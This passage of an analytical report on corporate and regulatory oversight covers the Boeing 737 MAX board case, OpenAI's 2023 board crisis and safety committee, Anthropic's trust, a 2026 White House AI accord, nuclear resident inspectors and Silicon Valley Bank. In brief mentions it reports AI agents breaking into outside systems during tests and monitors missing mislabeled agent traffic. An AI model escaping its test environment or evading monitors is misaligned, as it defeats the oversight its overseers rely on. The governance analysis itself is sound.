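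Boeing shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and that its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. They also alleged that directors had no regular agenda item on safety and that managers had no duty to report to them on it. JD Supra notes that the shareholders also accused the board of a misplaced focus on rapid production.

| Subject | What managers had | What the board allegedly received |
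|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | Internal safety reviews | No regular reports |
| Employees' safety concerns | Complaints and warnings | No channel for passing them to directors |
| 737 MAX program | Detailed technical information | Updates on production, cost and competition |

Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the directors, but they chose when to do so, and their reports were mostly favourable. Zurn held that occasional reports at management's discretion did not amount to a board-level system for monitoring safety, which was plainly mission critical for an aircraft maker.

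It was understandable for the directors to rely on others, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft and few directors could have judged the design of its flight controls. But even without that expertise, they could have asked for a list of the most serious safety concerns that engineers had raised, or asked which single failures could cause a crash. It is uncertain whether they would have received truthful answers.

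### Between the two crashes

The first crash was an obvious warning to the board. The shareholders alleged that CEO Dennis Muilenburg first wrote to the directors about it roughly a week later. In mid-November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS. The board held a call about the crash later that month, and attendance was optional. Muilenburg told the directors that the aircraft was safe.

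The board then held regular meetings in December and February. In February, according to the complaint, it decided to put off its own investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. The second crash happened the following month, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

The crashes were 132 days apart, almost as long as the 134 days the hypothetical quarterly committee could take to stop a problem. Boeing's board held two regular meetings and a special call in that time, so its failure to act in time was not due to meeting too rarely. At each meeting and on the call, it relied heavily on the managers whose aircraft had crashed. Hiring an independent engineer in November would probably have helped more than another meeting in January.

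The board had some reason to wait for the regulators, because a second investigation could have interfered with theirs, and early evidence also raised questions about Lion Air's maintenance. But airlines were still flying the aircraft, so the directors also needed to know whether it was safe enough to keep flying in the meantime. Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board had no proper reporting system and that it ignored a warning sign.

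The directors settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported, so the allegations never went to trial. Insurers paid, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. The decision is good evidence of what Delaware courts expect from a board, but weaker evidence of what each director knew.

Boeing's board created a permanent aerospace safety committee in 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. A group of experts that reported to the FAA the next month found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. A safety committee gives directors time to discuss safety, but they can't discuss a problem, such as the missing bolts, if nobody reports it.

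### When managers write the reports

A management report may contain no bad news because nothing is wrong or because nobody passed the bad news on. The more often managers report the problems they know about, the more a clean report should reassure directors.

Suppose a program has a serious problem in one of every five quarters, and managers know about it each time. If they report it half the time, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem only from 20% to 11%. If they report it nine times out of ten, a clean report lowers the chance to about 2%. If they never report it, a clean report leaves the chance at 20%.

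Directors can estimate this rate. The benefits committee could have someone pick ten serious complaints from last year's files and check how many appeared in its papers. If only three did, the members should not be much reassured by a quarter in which few complaints reach them. A board can't read every complaint, so the committee should first decide which ones it expects to see.

If a board sets deadlines and definitions in advance, it can also use its reporting system to see when managers miss a deadline or change a definition. Suppose the error rate falls from 4% to 2% in the quarter when managers stop counting claims that a caseworker corrected. Directors who see only a chart will probably credit the managers with an improvement, but those who have the old definition can ask for the rate to be calculated as before.

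### What directors know about AI

Recent surveys suggest that many directors would struggle to question a report on AI. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, by Robert Maciejko and three co-authors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, collects several of these surveys. Two-thirds of directors told EY in 2025 that their boards did not know enough about AI. A 2026 survey by Protiviti and BoardProspects found that 26% discussed AI at every meeting. The National Association of Corporate Directors found in 2025 that 27% had formally added AI governance to their committees' charters.

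The Conference Board, a business research group, reported that the share of large public companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Only 23% of directors described themselves as fluent in AI. Lawyers may have added some of those disclosures as a precaution, and directors are not reliable judges of their own fluency. Maciejko and his co-authors advise boards or recruit for them, so they have an interest in finding a gap. But the surveys agree, and directors have little reason to understate what they know.

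Maciejko and his co-authors describe a "clueless board" that leaves AI to the chief technology officer and gets a sanitised two-page update each quarter. They contrast it with a board that approves every AI project because competitors are moving quickly. They recommend giving directors a few indicators each quarter, with rules for when managers must escalate a problem. One would cover any use of AI the board has prohibited. Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, told them that boards often take comfort from having a policy, a framework and some training. She wants boards to ask "what evidence shows they work".

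They would also divide AI oversight among existing committees instead of creating a new one. This makes sense for a retailer that uses AI for stock control and customer service. It seems riskier for a company whose main product is AI, because each committee may assume that another is watching the most dangerous systems. Boeing's audit committee was responsible for risk but did not regularly examine aircraft safety.

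Akin Gump says directors have no settled minimum standard for AI like the detailed rules for audit committees. It recommends that boards consider putting at least one director with AI experience on the committee in charge of it. One expert can ask better questions and explain the answers to colleagues. But if the others defer to her, the board will depend on one part-time director as well as on the managers.

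### Letting directors search the records

AI tools might reduce this dependence by letting directors examine company records themselves. One person reading 500 pages a day would need about five years to read the records Boeing gave its shareholders. An AI tool could search them far faster and pick out safety complaints that never appeared in the board's papers. It could also compare a draft board report with the underlying test results and list what managers had left out.

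The research gives some support to this idea. Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors improve performance when information is easy to get, and a good search tool would make it easier. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the tool would let the board learn more without the CEO's help, though it might not fully replace that help. In the earlier numerical example, a fully independent board that found the information by itself 90% of the time would have an expected loss of 0.045, slightly worse than the 0.040 for a friendlier board whose CEO always shared it.

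False alarms would be a practical problem. Suppose employees send 200,000 messages a month, and 20 of them describe a serious safety problem. A tool that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will find 18 of the 20 serious messages and raise about 1,000 false alarms. One person checking 50 flagged messages a day would need a month of full-time work to review them all. Directors can't do this between meetings, so they would still need staff or internal auditors who answer to the board.

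The tool may also make mistakes that directors cannot recognise. Akin Gump gives the example of a company that used AI to draft answers for an earnings call. One answer misdescribed the company's compliance with disclosure rules, and nobody checked it properly. A director who relies on an AI summary of engineering records could likewise miss an error, and might wrongly accuse a manager of hiding something. The tool should link each finding to the original document so that somebody who understands the document can check it.

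Managers could still control which records the tool can search. METR found that Anthropic's monitors missed mislabeled agent traffic, and a tool that searched only those monitors' records would have missed it too. Employees who know that directors can search their messages may discuss awkward subjects by phone. To discourage this, the board could search only formal records, such as test results, incident logs and complaints, and keep its own copies. It would miss some candid remarks, but engineers would have less reason to stop writing them down.

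Lawyers may worry that a tool will create evidence against the board. If it flags 1,000 messages and one describes the cause of a later disaster, shareholders could argue that the directors had been warned. A board can reduce this legal risk by deciding in advance who checks the results, how quickly, and which ones go to the directors. Refusing to use the tool would not be a safe alternative for a mission-critical risk.

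The benefits committee could start by having a staff member use a tool each month to compare all rejected claims by language, type of claim and model version, then read 50 of the most suspicious ones. If February's model rejected claims in poor English twice as often as January's had, she would learn this without waiting for the managers to mention it. She would still need the managers to explain why. They would soon become less willing to help if the committee treated every unexpected figure as misconduct.

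## Boards of AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and the 2026 White House accord

Between the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's directors relied on their chief executive's word that the aircraft was safe. OpenAI's directors lost trust in theirs, Sam Altman, and dismissed him on 17 November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later. AI companies have since tried less drastic ways for boards to control managers, including a committee that can delay a release, a trust that elects directors and, under a White House accord, outside auditors who report to the board.

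### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that built and sold its models. Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

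Keach Hagey gives examples in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The outside directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting.

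Meeting more often would not have fixed this, since the directors had learned less from six hours with the managers than from one conversation in a corridor. A standing rule that the joint safety board send its decisions straight to the directors might have fixed it, because they would have seen that there was only one approval, not the three Altman claimed.

By autumn 2023 the directors also had evidence from the management team. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved. The directors had therefore become less dependent on Altman for information partly by relying on Sutskever and Murati.

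Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board when he returned, rejected her claims in *The Economist*. They wrote that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. Their point about the model is fair, and few people at OpenAI expected the product to become so popular. But the choice of reporting rule matters, because a duty to tell the board about every new public product would have covered ChatGPT and a duty limited to new models would not.

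The new board also hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

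These findings are compatible with much of what Toner said. A director can distrust what a chief executive says about safety checks without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The summary did not settle whether Altman had given the board inaccurate information, and OpenAI did not release a full report. The directors who supervised the review had been appointed under the agreement that reinstated Altman. The findings may still be right, but outsiders have only the company's summary to judge them by.

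### Why the dismissal did not last

There was little doubt about the board's legal power, but *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how quickly it became useless. The directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman quit the same day. By the next day, under pressure from investors and employees, the board reportedly wanted both men back. On 19 November it appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. On 20 November, Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research lab, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Altman and Brockman returned on 22 November. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo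 kept his seat.

A board that dismisses a chief executive can't make employees work for the next one. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, and Microsoft's promise of jobs made it easy for them to leave. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. If 96% of them had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company that had lost most of its value.

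The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between Altman, whom they knew, and directors who had shown them no evidence and offered only a sentence about his candour. WilmerHale criticised the old board for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. Toner says the directors told almost nobody because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

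Both points seem partly right. A board without its own staff has to question employees to investigate properly, which alerts the chief executive, but if it acts before he notices, it has to rely on evidence that few others have seen. If the directors had already had a lawyer or auditor who routinely interviewed employees, a few more interviews in October would have attracted little attention.

By that point, too, the directors' main remaining sanction was the most disruptive one. A board that can delay a single product for a month needs much less evidence to justify the delay, and employees are unlikely to resign en masse over it. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee, though OpenAI had already set one up without such a law.

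### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI announced in May 2024 was not independent at first. Altman was one of its four members, alongside Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to review the company's safeguards.

That September, OpenAI made the committee a permanent oversight body without Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, served with D'Angelo and Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee would get regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company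 had addressed safety concerns.

Kolter and Nakasone bring expertise that most corporate boards lack. But the committee's information came largely from company leaders, who had also caused the old board's trouble. OpenAI did not say how often the committee would meet. Meeting frequency may not matter much for release decisions, because each major launch prompts a briefing, but it matters more for gradual problems, such as a monitoring team that loses a few people each month.

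In October 2025 the committee gained some outside backing. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions in a *Statement of No Objection*, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with the company. The main conditions for safety oversight were:

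- The committee stays with the nonprofit, which appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the business, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- On safety and security questions, directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

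The chair's access to board papers lets him compare what managers tell the committee with what they tell the directors responsible for the business. His independence is also clearer than that of the other three members, who sat on both boards at the time of the change and so had to judge safety while also hearing about revenue.

The conditions cover developing models as well as deploying them. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents began during a test, so a power limited to product launches would not have applied.

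Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until certain conditions were met, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether managers take care to satisfy the committee or the committee simply approves everything. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the releases the committee had delayed or changed, which would not reveal anything sensitive about the models.

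Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. They did not report who made the decision. If managers made it themselves, the halt reflects well on them but did not test the committee.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and later gave a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a say in who sits on the board. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, whose only important power is to elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it elects has grown over time and is now a majority. The trustees must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the public.

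Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Question | Terms in the filing |
|---|---|
| Who elects most directors? | The trust |
| Who decides almost everything else? | The seven co-founders, whose company holds one share with 50.1% of the vote |
| Can trustees own shares? | Not directly |
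| What if the founders give their shares away? | They keep the vote (each has pledged to give away 80%) |
| When does the founders' control end? | When fewer than three have remained in the holding company for 90 days |
| When does the trust's power end? | It has no end date, but can be amended |

Public shareholders get almost no control. That protects the company from investors who want faster releases, but it also removes a group that might complain if the board did its job badly.

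The trustees' independence depends partly on the rules for amending the trust. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule applies after the listing, and the founders' special share counts towards the supermajority, no such change could pass without the founders' support. They could then stop outside investors from weakening the trust, but they would also be best placed to weaken it themselves.

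The trust is further from the company's work than OpenAI's committee. The trustees choose directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive supervises the people who test models. Anthropic has said the trust must receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Under its 2024 safety policy, executives also had to tell the trustees about certain decisions on risky models before carrying them out. These are rights to information, and the trustees' main way to respond is to change who sits on the board.

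Electing directors is a slow way to influence an AI program. Suppose a trustee hears that managers have weakened a safeguard. She can ask the directors the trust elected to act, but if they disagree, the trust has to find and elect someone else, and the company may have released another model by then. The power is better suited to problems that build up over years, such as a board that gives more weight to revenue each time it meets. It might also be easier to use than the OpenAI board's power was in 2023, because replacing one director gives employees much less reason to revolt than dismissing a popular chief executive.

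But trustees need to stay long enough to see such changes. Two of the first five had left by April 2024, one to avoid conflicts with his main job and the other to join the US government's AI safety institute. People qualified for this role tend to have other demands on them.

### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the companies had recently disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside their tests.

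The signatories promised four layers of control. First, they will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for biological, chemical and cybersecurity threats, and make sure models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team will check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board will "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

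For directors, the auditors' reports are probably the most valuable part. In the earlier example, a program has a serious problem in one of every five quarters. If managers report half of the problems they know about, a clean report from them leaves an 11% chance of a serious problem. If an auditor who independently finds half of all problems also reports directly to the committee, and both reports are clean, the chance falls to about 6%.

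If the auditor reports to the managers instead, and the managers leave out whatever they would have left out of their own report, the committee learns nothing from the second clean report and the chance stays at 11%. The same happens if the auditor reports directly to the committee but sees only evidence the managers selected.

Separate reports are also useful when they disagree. OpenAI's old board had to ask for paperwork to discover that two of the three approvals Altman had claimed did not exist. A committee that receives one list of approvals from managers and another from an auditor only has to compare them to find such a discrepancy. OpenAI's 2024 arrangement relied on briefings from company leaders, so giving its committee a separate list from an auditor could improve on this.

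Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the firm that audits its accounts. The accord's four layers do not give the board committee these powers over the auditor. If managers choose the auditor and can decline to renew its contract, an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to soften bad news.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the companies have not agreed who is qualified to do an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work. Her examples are still plausible, and directors can deal with several of them by asking the auditor what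 it did not examine.

Directors are also less independent at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Musk does at SpaceX, so each can replace directors who oppose him. An independent committee at either company could document a problem and object to it, but would struggle to dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's trust cannot serve as the fourth layer because its trustees are not directors, but it elects most of the directors, who could.

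### Dates, but no penalties

The September text set no deadlines, penalties or required number of board committee meetings. The companies did agree to meet with one another regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

Trump initially suggested that about ten people would oversee the whole effort. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The people in this group are also very busy. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, also supervises the Pentagon's AI office and sits on its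 steering committee.

The force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Layer | Date set in December | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
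| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size and authority |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | How often it meets afterwards |

The wording on board committees is the weakest. The companies committed to having minimum standards in place, but the White House said only that they "will aim" to have their committees meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

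The first meetings may also come before the auditors have any findings. If a company hires an auditor on 31 December and holds its first committee meeting on 31 January, the auditor has 31 days to work, but even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. The January meeting could still be useful if the committee approves the audit's scope, secures the auditor's right to contact the chair between meetings and sets a date for the first findings. If the members only hear managers describe the new controls, they will have the same kind of information OpenAI's board had in 2022.

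The companies have no agreed schedule after January. Desai describes a joint offering by AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The companies would also need to retest after major updates.

### Can AI companies police themselves?

Trump argues that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. He also expects fear of failure to keep the companies careful. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Both arguments have some merit, because the engineers who build a model usually know the most about it, and a company preparing to sell shares has a lot to lose from a public disaster.

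A better argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make and revise them quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House task force's legislative proposals obsolete. The accord's signatories agreed to have auditors within about three months of signing, while Congress gave the Pentagon two years to assess its major AI systems. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is meant to leave room for innovation, including in safety.

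The main objection is that the companies' interests differ from the public's. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that AI developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing one another, while the American people bear the consequences. He wants legal liability and regulation. Toner and McCauley had joined OpenAI's board thinking the company might be able to govern itself, but they concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

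Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other", which seems unlikely to work for the riskiest systems. Google cannot inspect Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic would have good commercial reasons to refuse if Google asked. Rivals may notice a dangerous product once it is public, when everyone else would notice it too.

On the day the accord was signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff concerns about security months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is accurate, the episode supports the accord's design, because a board committee that heard directly from the internal team might have stepped in. It also weakens the case for leaving that design voluntary, because executives who dislike a warning can be slow to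 set up the channel that would carry it to the board.

Signatories including Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start, and its text allows that Congress may later write the four layers into law. Three additions would make the biggest difference for the board committees: a minimum number of meetings, a deadline for audit findings, and a duty to tell the government if managers dismiss an auditor. None would require Congress to decide how to test a model, so they should go out of date more slowly than technical rules.

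Even without a new law, the accord could create some legal pressure on companies incorporated in Delaware. Directors there are most exposed to liability when they ignore a warning about a mission-critical risk, and it is hard to deny having been warned when an auditor has put it in a written report. This gives a committee good reason to act on the reports it receives, but it also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer an auditor with a narrow scope.

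## On-site inspectors at nuclear plants and banks, and proposals for AI companies

The outside auditors that AI companies agreed to hire under the White House accord can visit, report and leave. Nuclear and bank supervisors instead use on-site inspectors, their own officials who work continuously at or with the organisation they oversee. These inspectors can notice a problem long before the next scheduled review. But inspectors were present for years while acid ate into the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor, and bank supervisors had listed many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed.

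### How resident inspectors work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, used to send inspectors from regional offices. They spent about 25% of their time at the sites, according to a GAO report, *Is It Working*. After a trial that began in 1974, the NRC started stationing inspectors at plants in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors.

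The NRC's current manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), which took effect in July, assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. No site should go more than three working days in a row without a resident inspector or a qualified substitute. Federal regulations (reproduced by FindLaw) require the plant's owner to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees.

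Resident inspectors attend the plant's status meetings, read control room logs several times a week and tour the areas that matter most for safety. Under the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), they can also follow an operator on rounds to find unrecorded faults. If gathering information on one issue will take more than about half an hour, they should open a formal inspection. Plant employees can also bring safety concerns directly to them.

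Visiting NRC teams usually announce their inspections, but resident inspectors do not have to. At each site, NRC inspectors must together spend at least 50 hours a year checking the plant at night, on weekends or on holidays, and they should avoid a predictable pattern. That is less than 1% of the nights and weekends in a year, so the visits probably do more to keep staff careful than to catch particular lapses.

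An inspector who finds a significant problem tells the plant's managers and a branch chief at the NRC's regional office. The plant should track and fix minor problems itself. The NRC describes more serious ones in an inspection report and grades them by risk as green, white, yellow or red. A white finding or worse generally leads to extra inspections. After a serious event, the head of the regional office can send a special team, and the NRC's top staff official can order a larger investigation. The commissioners could not follow every plant themselves, but a review group may report directly to them after an extraordinary event.

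The NRC is now cutting much of the other inspection work that supports these residents. In 2026 the commissioners approved cutting resources by about 38% for safety inspections and 50% for security inspections, while keeping at least two residents at every operating reactor, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The team inspection of how well a plant finds and corrects its own problems will take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four, although this procedure has produced the most findings.

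The main argument for the cuts is that American reactors have a strong recent safety record. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, lawmakers questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight. With fewer specialists visiting, the NRC will depend more on the two generalists at each site to recognise a problem.

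### What the inspectors saw at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio when the nozzle tipped sideways, and they found a cavity beside it. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water, which it was not designed to do. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its coolant.

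The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction and had leaked through a crack in the nozzle. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes several years of warning signs:

| Sign | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | Normally below 0.1 gallons a minute; reached 0.8 after a change to some pipes, and stayed at 0.1–0.3 after staff reversed the change |
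| Acid on the air coolers | Staff cleaned them 28 times with the reactor running, from November 1998 to February 2002 |
| Clogged filters in the radiation monitors | Staff had replaced them monthly, but at times had to do so daily |
| Rust in those filters | Appeared in May 1999; a laboratory said it probably came from a very small steam leak |
| Acid on the reactor's lid | Staff found it during the 1996, 1998 and 2000 shutdowns |

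The NRC knew about many of these signs. Resident inspectors discussed them with their branch chief, who recorded them in his daily logbook for about three years. He said he normally raised most such issues at the regional office's daily meeting, but senior managers mostly did not remember hearing about them. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 also covered the leakage or related conditions.

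In spring 2000 the senior resident inspector learned that there was acid on the reactor's lid, perhaps the most important warning sign, but he did not investigate or tell his supervisor. A later GAO report includes a picture of the rust and acid that plant staff showed the resident inspector that year. A visiting inspector observed tests of a weld on the lid in the same week that staff filmed the deposits, but he later did not recall seeing any.

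The inspector's silence is easier to understand because most NRC staff expected leaking water to turn to steam and leave dry crystals, which do little harm to steel. But tests had found that acid solution from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, the acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the time between the spring 2000 shutdown and the discovery. Some people at the NRC knew about these tests, but most did not.

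Davis-Besse also had a reputation as a good performer, and the regional office was busy with plants that seemed worse. When the branch chief asked about the leak, the plant's managers gave him plausible explanations, such as leaking valves. The plant's quality auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid after reading the paperwork, without looking at the lid or watching the video.

The task force's main criticism of the NRC's oversight of the plant was that nobody had put the signs together. The same could happen in the benefits program. An inspector there might notice more complaints in February, a growing backlog and caseworkers overturning fewer rejections. Each has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that caseworkers have stopped checking the model's decisions. Somebody needs time to compare such signs, and a colleague who has not heard the managers explain each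 one may find this easier.

The NRC also missed a chance to stop the reactor sooner. In 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at a similar plant, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to check their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until spring. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the reactor down, but after the company sent more information, it accepted 16 February as a compromise. This let the plant run for almost seven weeks past the deadline, probably with most of the cavity already there.

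The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Under the current instructions, resident inspectors track leakage trends and regularly update their branch chief on the leak rate and the plant's response. This makes it harder for a known leak to be treated as routine. These updates help less when an inspector wrongly believes a problem is harmless, so inspectors also need to hear about new research and accidents elsewhere.

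### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can do much of their work without visiting a bank. Large banks send them some reports every day. In 2014 the Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups, according to Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not one of those eight, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and came under closer supervision as it grew.

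The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to move their money quickly if they became worried. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Supervisors had identified important weaknesses well before then. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave the Senate most of these dates in testimony later that month:

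| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Issued six findings on how the bank managed its access to cash |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on board oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating for management |
| August 2022 | Started work on an enforcement action |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank managed interest rate risk |

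Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported, citing the Fed's review of 28 April, that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The enforcement action was still unfinished. In announcing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) said that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming, and that they did not do enough about the vulnerabilities they had found.

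In the earlier formula for delay, the second failure is a very large d, the time needed to decide and act. More than a year passed between the first findings on cash and the bank's collapse. Sending more inspectors to find more weaknesses would not have shortened d. The number of findings may have been part of the problem, since a fatal weakness in a list of 31 can look like unfinished paperwork. A review body would learn more from a short list of overdue findings, each with the name of the official who must decide on it.

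Barr wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". He partly blamed an earlier policy change that had "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards", in a passage quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures* links this change to Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor. Barr had some interest in blaming the previous leadership, and he had himself been in the job since July 2022, before work on the enforcement action began. The slowness was not limited to one bank or agency. The same article describes how supervisors at Signature Bank in New York delayed their reports and failed to get its leaders to fix known problems.

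Supervisors may also have been too reassured by how healthy the bank looked. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would require supervisors to assess future risks as well as current financial figures. It is hard to know whether faster enforcement would have saved the bank. By August 2022 its bonds had already lost a lot of value, and a public penalty might have frightened depositors. An order issued a year earlier would have had a better chance of saving it.

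### Proposals for inspectors at AI companies

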